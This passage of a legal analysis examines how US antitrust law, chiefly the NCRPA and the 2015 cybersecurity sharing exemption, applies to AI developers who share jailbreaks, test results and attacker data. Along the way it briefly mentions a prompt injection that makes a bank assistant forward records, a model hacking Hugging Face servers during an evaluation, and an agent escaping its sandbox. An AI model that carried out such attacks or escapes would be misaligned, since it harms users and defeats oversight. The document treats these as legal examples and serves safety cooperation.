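The Act's definition of a joint venture covers "any group of activities, including attempting to make, making, or performing a contract". The word "including" implies that companies can have a joint venture without a contract. But section 3, which guarantees review under the rule of reason, protects only conduct in "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture". Felstead points out this mismatch and warns that it may leave some desirable collaborations without the guarantee.

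The mismatch is a problem because very little counts as an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The cardboard-box makers' informal understanding in *Container Corporation* was enough, but a court might find a similar one too vague to be a contract. Two researchers who regularly trade jailbreaks could therefore be sued under Section 1 over an agreement too informal for section 3 of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to protect.

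The contract may not have to be a formal written document. Congress referred to a "written agreement" in the provision on notification but only to a "contract" in section 3, which suggests it saw a difference. Under ordinary contract law, an exchange of emails could be enough if each company promises to report serious jailbreaks to the other. No court appears to have decided how much formality section 3 requires, but companies can avoid the question by signing a document.

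Protection for negotiations is less certain than for a signed contract, because the Act's definition of a joint venture includes "attempting to make" a contract, but section 3 omits those words. Suppose two developers describe their unreleased models while negotiating a testing agreement, and the talks then fail. A plaintiff could argue that they never made a contract and that Congress omitted attempts deliberately. The developers would answer that negotiating is part of making a contract. They could reduce the risk by signing a short contract for a preliminary study before revealing technical details.

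Section 3's guarantee of rule-of-reason review adds little for information exchanges, because courts already apply that rule to them. Congress also excluded most of the agreements that are likely to be illegal per se. The guarantee mainly helps if a plaintiff tries to present a research project as a per se violation. It also covers claims under similar state laws, which is useful because state courts can interpret those laws more strictly than federal courts interpret the Sherman Act.

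Section 3 also requires a court to consider competition in markets for research and development as well as for finished products. According to Wright, the congressional report on the final 1984 bill counts any firm with the ability and incentive to do comparable research. Wright would also consider universities, non-profits and government laboratories. Since 1993, courts have been able to count worldwide capacity where appropriate.

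Under that approach, companies that study jailbreaks together have many competitors, including academic groups and Chinese developers. Far fewer organisations can study dangerous capabilities in the most advanced unreleased models. The congressional report also warned that a research venture may harm competition if it includes a large share of the companies selling existing products. If all the leading developers joined an exchange, they would have to address that concern even if many other organisations were competing in the same research.

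### Five collaborations

Courts have given developers very little help in applying these provisions. Wright knew of no reported litigation on the Act in 1986. Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures*, found no case that applied it and only a handful that mentioned it. In one of those cases, which involved a software venture registered under the Act, the appeals court said in a footnote that the registration had no direct importance for the issues it had to decide. No court appears to have applied the Act to AI developers, so developers have to rely mainly on its wording.

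A researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model might make an unplanned call to an acquaintance there. The jailbreak is research information, and the call avoids the exclusions if the two discuss only the prompt and its effect. But section 3 does not apply because they have no contract, and they also have no written agreement to notify.

The researcher may not need the protection, because a one-way warning is probably not an agreement under Section 1. If the companies had already signed a contract to report jailbreaks to each other, the researcher would be performing that contract by calling, and section 3 would apply.

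A written agreement to test each other's unreleased models has a good claim to qualify. The tests are experiments, the companies exchange and analyse the results, and the contract satisfies section 3. The main difficulty is the exclusion for information about production. A tester inevitably learns that the model exists and roughly what it can do, and the project reasonably requires the tester to know both. It may also require some details of how the developer trained the model, if the tester needs them to interpret the results.

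The tester does not need the price, the planned customers or the launch date. If testing must finish by a certain date, the developer can give that date without explaining the reason for it. Even with these precautions, a court would review the agreement under the rule of reason and could still find that it harmed competition.

The 1984 congressional report stated that the Act would not protect joint activity whose sole purpose was to prepare a product for sale. A plaintiff might use that statement against tests run shortly before a launch. It carries less weight now that Congress has added production to the Act's list of purposes, but the companies would still benefit from recording the safety questions they want to answer.

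A standing exchange of attackers' identifiers is much less certain to qualify. If analysts at several companies study the attackers' accounts to learn how attackers work and develop better ways of detecting them, they are systematically studying observable facts. If the companies only circulate names and addresses so that each can block them, the activity looks more like security work than research. A developer would then have to argue that the identifiers are production information.

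The exchange could also fall under the exclusion for information about sales or distribution, because a banned account belonged to a customer. That exclusion does not apply if the project reasonably requires the identifiers, but the project must still have a qualifying purpose. Calling the exchange "research" would not be enough. In *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court refused to let companies justify suppressing competition by labelling their arrangement a joint venture. A promise by every member to ban the listed accounts would be excluded in any case, because it restricts whom each company supplies. The 2015 cybersecurity sharing law may be a better basis for sharing some of these identifiers.

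Joint development of a safety benchmark is the clearest of the five cases. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Designing one involves experimentation and the testing of techniques, and trying it out produces research information. A written contract would satisfy section 3. Members can finish the project without sharing information about prices or launch dates or promising anything about their own products.

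Competing power-tool manufacturers have used the Act for safety research. In October 2003, Black & Decker, Hitachi, Bosch and other saw makers filed notice of a joint venture to prevent injuries from saw blades, according to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2003). They planned to research systems that detect skin or brake the blade, share confidential information, and license the resulting technology to the public on non-discriminatory terms. A second venture, to develop mechanical blade guards, also included Black & Decker and Bosch (Federal Register, 2006). These notices do not amount to official approval of the ventures.

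The saw industry also shows how joint work on safety can lead to accusations of exclusion. SawStop, a company with its own safety technology, sued Black & Decker and other manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to keep it off the market by boycotting the technology and corrupting the process for setting a safety standard (Judge Agee, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc.*, 2015). The appeals court rejected the claim about the standard but let the boycott claim go forward, as Benedict explains on the *Wake Forest Law Review* website. Developers who build a benchmark together would invite a similar claim if they agreed not to use a start-up's competing test.

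Developers who share a benchmark should remain free to create stricter tests of their own. The Act would normally not cover a promise not to research anything beyond the shared benchmark. In a case from the 1960s that Wright discusses, the government accused car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control devices. The companies had little reason to hurry, because the devices would raise their costs without attracting more buyers. The case ended in a decree that forbade them to conspire to delay the devices. AI developers may be similarly tempted to delay safeguards that cost money or annoy customers.

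The last case is a promise not to release a model until it passes a shared test. Developing the test can qualify, but the promise cannot, because the promise restricts how each company supplies its own product. A promise to stop training as well would restrict either production or other research, depending on how a court classified training, and the Act has an exclusion for each. These exclusions apply even if the companies show that the delay is necessary for safety. Felstead reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion about pauses and proposes amending the Act to allow some of them.

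The companies could instead promise to run the test and share the results, while each decides for itself whether to release its model. That promise also imposes a requirement on members, but one the project reasonably needs. The promise to delay release could still be lawful outside the Act, though it would carry the serious risks of an agreement to restrict output.

### Two readings of the Act

Two analyses disagree about how useful the Act is to AI developers. Felstead thinks it may protect many kinds of joint safety research. Likely examples are designing and testing methods for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and exchanging benchmarks for how well models withstand such attacks. Schnabel and Crane, in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), argue that the Act's notification process will generally be unavailable because formal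 contracts often do not suit fast-moving work.

The wording supports Felstead on planned research. Both examples involve recognised forms of technical work that companies can easily put in a contract. But they are also among the easiest cases, because they don't require developers to reveal much about unreleased products or involve customers' identities. Felstead's reading therefore gives less assurance to a company that wants to share attackers' accounts or the results of testing its next model.

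Companies that can foresee the need to cooperate can sign an agreement in advance and act on it quickly when a threat appears. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed one in 2025 and have since shared jailbreaks, although that alone does not show that their exchange qualifies under the Act. Schnabel and Crane are right that researchers cannot stop to negotiate a contract whenever they discover an urgent threat, but their conclusion is too broad for companies that can plan ahead. Their argument concerns notification, which depends on a written agreement, and they do not discuss whether section 3 might apply without one.

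An advance agreement works less well for companies that did not expect to need each other. Schnabel and Crane note that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member of the Forum. If a ten-person company finds a flaw that affects a large developer's model, the two probably have no contract that covers it. An advance agreement may also fail to cover a new type of threat, and the companies would then have to extend it before relying on it.

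Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, even though they had a signed agreement. The Act's exclusions may be a larger obstacle here than its contract requirement. Developers might want to agree to refuse the same customers or limit early access to their models, and the Act would not cover either agreement, however carefully they wrote it.

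Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill and supports it, so they have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of existing law. Felstead reads the Act more generously but also favours new legislation. On the text alone, Felstead's argument is stronger on planned research, and Schnabel and Crane's is stronger on improvised contact between companies without an agreement.

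### Separate protection for standards bodies

Developers may want their safety test to become an industry standard. The Act separately protects an organisation that develops voluntary consensus standards, which companies can choose whether to follow. Under section 3, courts must apply the rule of reason to the organisation's work in writing, revising or interpreting a standard, or using it to check whether products comply. The organisation can also notify the agencies to limit the damages it could owe.

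To qualify, the organisation must follow procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 4301* (2022) includes Congress's explanation of what these principles require:

- The organisation notifies everyone it knows the work will affect, and gives them a chance to take part.
- No single interest group dominates.
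- People can readily obtain essential information about proposed and final standards.
- Participants reach substantial agreement on all important points after considering every view and objection.
- Anyone can state a position, have the organisation consider it, and appeal against an unfavourable decision.

To meet these conditions, a private group of leading AI developers would have to let smaller developers, customers and other affected groups take part, and prevent its founders from controlling the outcome. Publishing a test would not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange has limited membership and confidential material, and was not designed to work this way.

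Felstead suggests exploring whether an outside auditor that evaluates several developers' models could act as a standard-setting authority. An auditor that writes a test on its own would probably not qualify, because the Act requires consensus. It would have a better case if it developed the test through an open process and then used it to check models.

The list of exclusions is shorter for standards work than for joint ventures. It covers unnecessary exchanges of commercial information, dividing markets, and agreements that set or restrain prices. It does not include restrictions on output, so a standards organisation might keep the guarantee while developing a voluntary standard that recommends certain tests before release. But if developers promised one another to withhold any model that failed those tests, that would be their own agreement, and the organisation's protection would not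 cover it.

Congress excluded the participating companies from the definition of a standards development organisation. The limit on damages also does not change the liability of people who take part directly in unlawful standards work if they are not full-time employees of the organisation and they or their employers are in a business likely to benefit directly. A developer therefore does not gain the organisation's protection by sending an engineer to a standards committee. A separate clause, reproduced in the U.S. Code, leaves the companies' treatment under existing law unchanged.

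Congress distinguished between standards organisations and the companies on their committees because they have different incentives. It found that standards organisations do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations in their work and generally have little money to defend themselves. It feared that without some relief they would cut back on work the government relies on. A company on a standards committee may have much more to gain, for example by writing a test that its own model passes easily and a competitor's does not.

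Companies can still use both parts of the Act by developing a test together as a joint venture and then offering it to a standards body for open debate. The saw makers did something similar. The CPSC, the federal regulator of consumer products, reports that in June 2006 their venture on blade guards made a submission to Underwriters Laboratories, which sets product-safety standards. The joint-venture protection would cover the research if it qualified, but not everything the companies later did on the standards committee.

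Participants may face a lawsuit like the one Golden Bridge Technology brought over mobile-phone standards. It accused Nokia, Motorola, Qualcomm and other companies of conspiring not to deal with it. All were members of the same non-profit standards organisation. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case in *Golden Bridge Technology, Inc. v. Nokia, Inc* (Davis, 2006). The companies later won without a trial, and the appeals court upheld that result in *Golden Bridge Technology, Inc* (Garza, 2008).

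## Filing a notification and what it protects against

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) automatically applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, but companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC to limit the damages they could owe. Filing is voluntary, and the agencies do not decide whether the venture is lawful. The notification requires little paperwork but has deadlines, and the limit on damages covers only the activities the companies describe.

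### From signature to protection

If two AI developers sign a written agreement on 8 January 2027 to study jailbreaks together, they have until 8 April to file a notification, because the Act gives joint ventures 90 days from the date of the agreement. Either developer can file on behalf of both, but it must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission at the same time.

The Justice Department's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a guide last updated in April 2025, explains what to send. The main item is a letter giving the venture's name, nature and objectives, and its members' names and addresses. The developers also send a draft of the public notice, as a Word file with prescribed margins, and name someone who can approve the final wording. A production venture must also disclose the location of its main production facilities and the nationality of its members and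 of anyone who controls them.

The Justice Department instructs its antitrust staff to look in the letter for anything that would justify a preliminary inquiry, and to check that they have enough information to write the notice. An inquiry does not delay publication. If the letter is inadequate, staff tell the filer and publish nothing until they receive an adequate one. The filer cannot ask a court to overrule them.

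Filing brings the venture to the attention of the agencies that might investigate it. For honest safety research, the added risk of an investigation seems small. As Felstead notes, investigations are expensive, and the agencies do not open one merely because competitors are working together.

The government has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. The members see the proposed text first, and the Justice Department asks them to raise any objection within two working days. The department's template, *Joint Venture Notice*, lists the members and includes a standard sentence stating that they filed to limit the damages a plaintiff could recover.

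If the developers file on 1 February and the notice appears on 18 February, the limit takes effect on 18 February. If the department misses its deadline, the limit takes effect on 3 March, when the 30 days have passed, even if the notice appears months later. But Congress made the limit depend on the government eventually publishing a notice, so the developers should check that it has.

On the Act's wording, the limit applies to claims that a plaintiff files after the notification takes effect, even if the conduct came earlier. If the notification covers something the developers did in January, a customer who sues over it on 20 March could recover only actual damages. A customer who sues on 10 February, before the notice appears, could still claim treble damages.

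If a third developer joins on 1 June, the venture must report the change by 30 August to keep the limit. The Justice Department applies the same 90-day deadline to changes in a venture's activities or aims. These later filings need only describe what has changed. Standards organisations have 90 days from the start of work on a standard to file, and they do not have to report new members.

A filer can withdraw its notification at any time before publication, for example if it cannot agree on the wording with the Department of Justice. If it withdraws, it loses the Act's limit on damages.

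Only the notice becomes public. The rest of the notification is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and so is anything the agencies learn while investigating the venture for a possible antitrust violation. The agencies can disclose this material only in a court or administrative proceeding, under a protective order. Developers can therefore explain in the letter which kinds of unreleased model they plan to test, while the notice refers to research on AI safety in general. The limit on damages applies to conduct within the scope of the full notification.

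Developers cannot use the publication of their notice as proof that the government approved their venture. Congress barred both sides in a lawsuit from using the agencies' handling of a notification to support or answer an antitrust claim. Members can use the fact that they filed only to show that the limit on damages applies.

### What the members gain

If the limit applies, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, with interest, instead of three times the loss. Suppose customers prove that an unlawful exchange cost them $240 million, and that they suffered the loss two years before the judgment. Trebled, the award would be $720 million. With the limit, and interest at an assumed 4% a year, it would be about $260 million:

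$240 million × 1.04² ≈ $259.6 million

The interest rate is the one federal courts apply to unpaid judgments, which follows the yield on one-year US government debt. Interest runs from the earliest injury the plaintiff can prove, though the court can refuse some or all of it if awarding it would be unjust. The interest rarely comes close to cancelling the benefit of filing. At 4%, the award would take about 28 years to reach three times the original loss.

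The limit also affects whether anyone sues and how much a defendant might pay to settle. If the customers have a one in four chance of winning, the trebled claim is worth about $180 million on average before legal costs, compared with about $65 million for the limited claim. Lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds therefore have less reason to take the limited claim.

A small company may gain less than these figures suggest. Congress did not change the rule that each member can owe the full award, and a ten-person start-up could not pay either $260 million or $720 million.

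The limit applies to federal and state antitrust laws, and to suits that state attorneys general bring on behalf of residents. It therefore reduces what indirect buyers can recover in states that let them sue, but does not stop them from suing. Dougherty recounts that the Supreme Court cited the 1984 Act in *California v. ARC America* (1989) as indirect support for the view that federal antitrust law leaves room for state laws that let indirect buyers sue.

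The rules on legal fees apply to every qualifying venture, even one that has not filed a notification. A plaintiff who substantially wins recovers its costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee, as it would in most antitrust cases. Unusually, a defendant who substantially wins can recover its costs too, but only if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". The court can also reduce a winner's award to compensate the other side for frivolous or unreasonable conduct during the case, such as a baseless motion that took months to defeat.

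### What remains exposed

Developers who file on time and describe their work accurately still face several risks:

- **Government cases.** The agencies can investigate, seek court orders and, in the Justice Department's case, prosecute. The federal government can apparently also still claim treble damages for its own losses, for example as a buyer of AI services. The Act limits damages in private and state suits, but does not mention the separate provision for federal ones.
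- **Injunctions.** A private plaintiff can ask a court to stop the exchange, because the limit concerns only money. An order that stopped developers from warning one another about attacks could do more harm than an award of damages.
- **The cost of litigation.** The turkey producers needed seven years to defeat the claim about their information exchange. The limit does not make a case shorter, and members pay their own lawyers unless the claim was baseless.
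- **Conduct outside the notification.** If developers who registered a study of jailbreaks also exchange release dates, customers can claim treble damages for harm from the release dates. Mentioning release dates in the letter would probably not help, because the Act excludes such exchanges from the definition of a joint venture unless the project reasonably requires them.
- **Conduct that breaches an earlier decree.** If a court has already ordered the members to stop something they did as part of a joint venture, and they continue, the limit does not apply to that conduct. This covers decrees and orders issued after 11 October 1984.
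- **Foreign law.** Congress limited damages under US federal and state law only. A customer in Germany could still sue there under European rules.

### Extra conditions for joint production

Congress added two conditions for ventures that make a product or provide a service. One is that the principal production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Developers that share a service for filtering dangerous requests could meet this condition if they ran it from data centres in Virginia, but not if they ran it mainly from Ireland.

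Second, every member, and everyone who controls a member, must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans in joint production no worse than its own nationals. The Justice Department says that international agreements count as part of a country's law for this purpose, and that most countries qualify. Control means the power to direct a company's management or policies through shares, a contract or seats on the board. If one developer has an ineligible controlling investor, all the members could therefore lose the limit on damages for their joint production.

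The two conditions do not apply to research. In its filing guide, the department treats production ventures that fail them as ineligible to file. But the Act withholds the limit only from a venture's production, so a venture that also does research should be able to keep the limit for its research. Developers can avoid the question by signing separate agreements for research and production.

### MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

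MLCommons, an association that makes benchmarks for AI systems, shows how a large group can keep its filings up to date. It first notified the agencies on 15 September 2020. By September 2021, the Federal Register was publishing notices of new members. In a filing on 5 August 2025, MLCommons added 23 members, fifteen of them individuals, and removed one. It reported no change in its planned work.

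MLCommons reports changes in batches. It filed on 2 December 2024 and 26 February 2025, according to Federal Register notices, and again on 16 May, 5 August and 30 October 2025 and 29 January 2026. Consecutive filings were 79 to 91 days apart. A group that files at least every 90 days will report each change in time without tracking a separate deadline for each member. The last gap was 91 days, so if a member had joined on 30 October but missed that day's filing, MLCommons would have reported the change a day late.

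The government has been less prompt. The table gives dates for five MLCommons filings and one by the Utility Broadband Alliance, a group that works on communications networks for utilities. The last column applies the 30-day rule, assuming the agencies received each filing the day it was made.

| Filer | Filed | Notice published | Delay | Limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | 15 September 2020 | 29 September 2020 | 14 days | 29 September 2020 |
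| Utility Broadband Alliance | 21 October 2024 | 24 January 2025 (Federal Register) | 95 days | 20 November 2024 |
| MLCommons | 16 May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 26 days | 11 June 2025 |
| MLCommons | 5 August 2025 | 18 August 2025 (Federal Register) | 13 days | 18 August 2025 |
| MLCommons | 30 October 2025 | 2 January 2026 (Federal Register) | 64 days | 29 November 2025 |
| MLCommons | 29 January 2026 | 26 March 2026 (Federal Register) | 56 days | 28 February 2026 |

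The new members in the October 2025 filing included Amazon.com Services, which belongs to the same corporate group as a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum itself does not appear to have a notice in the Federal Register, and it does not mention a notification in its outline of its sharing agreement. In its progress update, the Forum says its "legal and technical infrastructure" ensures antitrust compliance, but it does not explain what the legal part involves.

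Without a published notice, the Forum's members do not have the limit on damages, but they still have the rule of reason and the fee rules if their exchange qualifies as a joint venture. The Forum may have filed and then withdrawn the filing before publication, in which case it would have stayed confidential. The members signed their agreement in March 2025, so the 90-day filing period ended by June 2025 at the latest. A written agreement for a new project would start a new period, but signing the same agreement again probably would not.

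### Common mistakes

The 90 days start when the companies enter into a written agreement to form the venture, which may be months before researchers begin work or anyone announces it. Counting from the wrong date is the easiest mistake to make. Developers may start the period without noticing if they sign a short contract for a preliminary study to protect their early discussions. Congress made no exception for late filers, and a plaintiff would argue that a late notification gives no protection.

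Another mistake is to describe the project too narrowly. Suppose a venture registers "research on jailbreaks", and a year later its members begin studying the accounts of people who use jailbreaks. A customer who sues over a wrongly reported account could argue that this work falls outside the notification. A better description might be "research, testing and information exchange on how people bypass AI models' safeguards, including patterns in attackers' accounts". If the work later goes beyond that description, the members can file again.

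A vague description of the venture is also risky. The Justice Department lets companies decide how much to disclose, but warns that the limit on damages depends on an adequate notification. If a notification gave the venture's purpose only as "promoting safe AI", a court would have very little to compare with what the companies did.

Companies can also leave a member out of the notification. The department's instructions, quoting the congressional report on the 1984 bill, call for a list of "the real parties in interest". A developer might sign through a subsidiary that has no employees, while researchers at the parent company do the work. If the notification listed only the subsidiary, a plaintiff could argue that the limit on damages doesn't cover the parent. Failing to report a change in membership could be worse, because the Act makes reporting it a condition of keeping the limit for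 the venture. A plaintiff could argue that every member lost its protection because one start-up went unreported. No court appears to have decided this question.

### How much companies have used the Act

A National Science Foundation table, *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, counts 524 new ventures from 1994 to 2003. Registrations rose from 63 in 1994 to 115 in 1995, then fell to 31 in 1998 and 22 in 2003. These figures exclude joint research that companies conduct without filing.

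*An econometric analysis of trends in research joint venture activity* offers a partial explanation for the fall. Companies disclosed fewer ventures when American firms were doing well in global high-technology markets than when they were doing badly. The pattern also changed after the Commerce Department created its Advanced Technology Program, which helped pay for industrial research. The decline may therefore reflect companies' need for joint research more than the value of the Act's protection.

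Economists have also used the filings to investigate whether joint research helps competitors collude, since a notification is no evidence that a venture is harmless. Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, studied ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. During that period the Justice Department made its leniency programme more attractive to cartel members who confess. The change made collusion riskier but did not alter the scientific benefits of joint research, so it should not have affected companies' decisions to join ventures if they joined only for the research.

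Companies became less likely to join a venture, by an average of 41% among makers of computers and chips, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in oil refining. Sovinsky describes the results as consistent with collusion. This evidence is indirect, because Sovinsky inferred the companies' motives from a change in their behaviour and did not observe them fixing prices.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) looked instead at changes in members' market shares. Members should usually gain customers from competitors outside the venture if joint research makes them more efficient, but lose customers to those competitors if they use the venture to restrict output and raise prices. The study found that collusion was more likely in large networks of direct competitors that belonged to several ventures at once.

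That finding is relevant to AI because the leading developers also meet in more than one organisation. A plaintiff could cite the finding to argue that repeated contact makes collusion easier, although it does not show that a venture to study jailbreaks will raise prices. Developers can answer that argument better if they send safety researchers to the meetings, keep sales staff away, and record what the participants discuss.

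Courts have rarely interpreted the Act. According to Dougherty, this makes lawyers reluctant to rely on it, but courts cannot interpret it until lawyers raise it. No court appears to have settled how to apply the damages limit.

The best-known case involving a registered venture was decided under ordinary antitrust law. Eight computer manufacturers formed the Open Software Foundation in 1988 to develop an operating system. The foundation invited bids for a security program, and Addamax lost to SecureWare. Addamax then sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment, alleging that the founders had rigged the contest and used their combined buying power to force down the price.

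In *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc* (Tauro, 1995), the judge refused to treat the venture as illegal per se, relying on the industry's complexity and on the fact that companies often save money legitimately by buying together. The foundation had registered under the Act, which could also have been a reason to refuse, but the ruling mentions the registration only as background.

Registration also did not prevent a dispute over the companies' motives. Hewlett-Packard had held a "Beat Sun" meeting about joining other manufacturers against Sun Microsystems, a competitor. Tauro found that internal papers of this kind raised a genuine question about whether the venture was a conspiracy. Addamax eventually lost because it failed to prove that the venture had caused its losses. The appeals court affirmed that result in *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* in 1998, ten years after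 the manufacturers formed the foundation. Since Addamax recovered nothing, the court did not need to consider how the Act would have limited its damages.

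## Using the exemption for cybersecurity information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 almost entirely exempts competitors from antitrust law when they share details of threats to computer systems. They can do so without a contract or a filing. The exemption covers information about an intrusion into an AI company's network, but not most of what developers learn about dangerous models. It ends on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

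### The agencies' reassurance in 2014

By 2014 many companies were exchanging warnings about cyberattacks, but some held back because their lawyers had told them that sharing with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In April that year the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

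The agencies reasoned that companies almost always share this information to protect their networks, and that it is usually very technical. One example was a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a piece of malware. A company can use it to block the malware, but not to work out a competitor's prices. The head of the Antitrust Division called properly designed sharing an "antitrust no-brainer", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC Opine on Information Sharing* (2014).

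The same reasoning supports sharing jailbreaks more strongly than it supports sharing test results on unreleased models, because the agencies distinguished threat information from information about output and business plans. They also warned that their analysis depends heavily on the facts, and that companies could still face antitrust problems if they used an information exchange to conceal price fixing.

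The statement described only how two agencies would probably act, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out that the statement gave companies no safe harbour or protection from liability, which was a main reason many of them supported legislation. Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) notes that the statement also did nothing about privacy law.

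Congress dealt with both problems in December 2015, 20 months after the statement. Schnabel and Crane think the new law made companies' position much clearer, though it may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed. A company sued for sharing a malware signature can now ask the court to dismiss the case because the exchange was exempt, instead of having to defend the exchange under the rule of reason.

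### What the exemption covers

The exemption appears in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Private entities do not violate antitrust law if, for cybersecurity purposes, they give each other a cyber threat indicator, a defensive measure, or help in preventing, investigating, or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. The exemption applies even to competitors who share only with each other, though news reports often describe the law as protection for companies that pass information to the government.

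Each of these terms has a statutory definition:

- A *private entity* is any person, company or non-profit, including its employees. Foreign powers do not qualify, so a developer could not rely on the exemption to share with an arm of a foreign government. A private start-up in Paris would qualify.
- A *cybersecurity threat* is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition leaves out actions that the First Amendment protects.
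- A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused, including what the attackers took.
- A *defensive measure* is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, such as a filter that spots malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A tool that damages someone else's system without permission does not count.
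- A *cybersecurity purpose* is the purpose of protecting a system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability.

The threatened system can belong to anyone, which matters because people who misuse a chatbot usually attack outsiders rather than the AI developer. If a group uses a chatbot to write emails that trick bank employees into revealing their passwords, developers can share details of the emails to protect the bank. If the emails only persuade pensioners to send money to a stranger, the exemption probably does not apply, because the fraud does not threaten any computer system.

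The exemption covers the Sherman Act, the FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust law to the extent that law is consistent with federal law. It is much stronger than the NCRPA's protection, which leaves members of a joint venture liable for actual damages. A separate provision bars any lawsuit over sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures in compliance with the law, and requires courts to dismiss such suits promptly.

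That provision does not mention assistance. If one developer lends its engineers to another after a break-in, both can rely on the exemption against an antitrust claim but may not have the wider protection against other claims, such as a privacy claim.

### Personal data and other duties

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can review each indicator itself or use software to remove the information. Suppose an attacker used a developer's chatbot to write a phishing email, and the developer wants to share that email. The attacker's email address can stay because it is directly related to the threat. The name of the employee who received the email probably isn't, so the developer should delete it.

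This duty is harder to carry out with chatbot logs, because an attacker's conversation may include a stolen customer database, or a request for help with a family problem in among the requests for malware. A developer that sends the whole log therefore risks breaching the duty. Sending only the relevant prompts leaves much less to remove.

Companies must also protect shared information against unauthorised access. Recipients must follow the sender's lawful restrictions on the information, so a developer can forbid competitors from showing a working exploit to their sales staff. Sharing with one company doesn't entitle others to similar information, which means a developer can warn only the two competitors it thinks are in danger.

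### What remains subject to ordinary antitrust law

Congress limited the exemption by stating that the law does not permit price fixing, dividing a market, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. Companies that exchange costs or customer lists have to defend the exchange under ordinary antitrust law, which does not automatically make it illegal.

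The reference to customer lists could be a problem for developers who share the accounts of banned users, since those users were once customers. The developers could argue that Congress meant lists that help companies compete for business, and that an attacker's identifiers are a standard part of a threat warning. Their argument would be stronger if they shared a few identifiers tied to a particular attack, with the evidence, than if they shared their whole database of banned accounts.

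Because the exemption excludes boycotts, developers should still decide separately whether to close an account. It also excludes future plans, which developers can easily disclose by accident. If a developer reports that hackers stole a model, its competitors need to know how the hackers got in, but not that the model was due for release in April.

### Which AI cases fit

No court appears to have applied the exemption to information about AI models, so the table gives estimates based on the definitions. Each estimate assumes that the developers share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and leave out commercial details.

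| What developers share | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How thieves stole a model's weights | Clearly | Theft from a computer system harms the confidentiality of the information in it. |
| Traces of an intrusion into a developer's network | Clearly | These are the standard kind of threat indicator. |
| Malware that someone wrote with a model | Clearly | The malware threatens computer systems, whoever or whatever wrote it. |
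| A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak private data | Probably | It defeats a safeguard on confidential information. |
| A jailbreak that produces working malware | Arguable | It defeats the model's refusal and may help attackers reach other systems. |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen | Probably not | The danger is to people and not to a computer system. |
| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Arguable | The accounts are deceptive, but they collect only the model's answers. |
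| A biological-risk test result | No | It describes what a model can do, not a threat to a system. |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If hackers steal them, the developer can describe both the stolen files and how the hackers took them, because Congress expressly included descriptions of stolen information. The exemption is less likely to cover a full account of the model's abilities, because competitors do not need one to protect their own weights.

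The definition of a threat covers an action on or through a system and does not specify who must take it, so the intruder can be an AI model. Schnabel and Crane mention a recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Under the exemption, OpenAI could tell competitors which weakness the model exploited.

The exemption probably also covers sharing information about a flaw that let an AI agent escape from its sandbox, even if the agent did no damage, because the flaw is a security vulnerability. But if engineers find that the model escaped because its training method rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, that finding is safety research, and the NCRPA is the better basis for sharing it.

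#### Jailbreaks

Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends largely on whether a model's refusals count as a security control. Congress defined a security control as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information against unauthorised efforts.

Suppose a bank's AI assistant can read customers' records, and an attacker sends it a document with hidden instructions to forward them. This attack fits the definition well because it defeats a safeguard on confidential data. Tricking a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen fits less well, because no data leaks and the servers keep running normally. The developer could argue that the trick damaged the system's integrity by making the model do what its operator had forbidden. That argument is strained, since integrity in computer security usually means that nobody has improperly altered a system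 or its data. Courts also tend to read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly.

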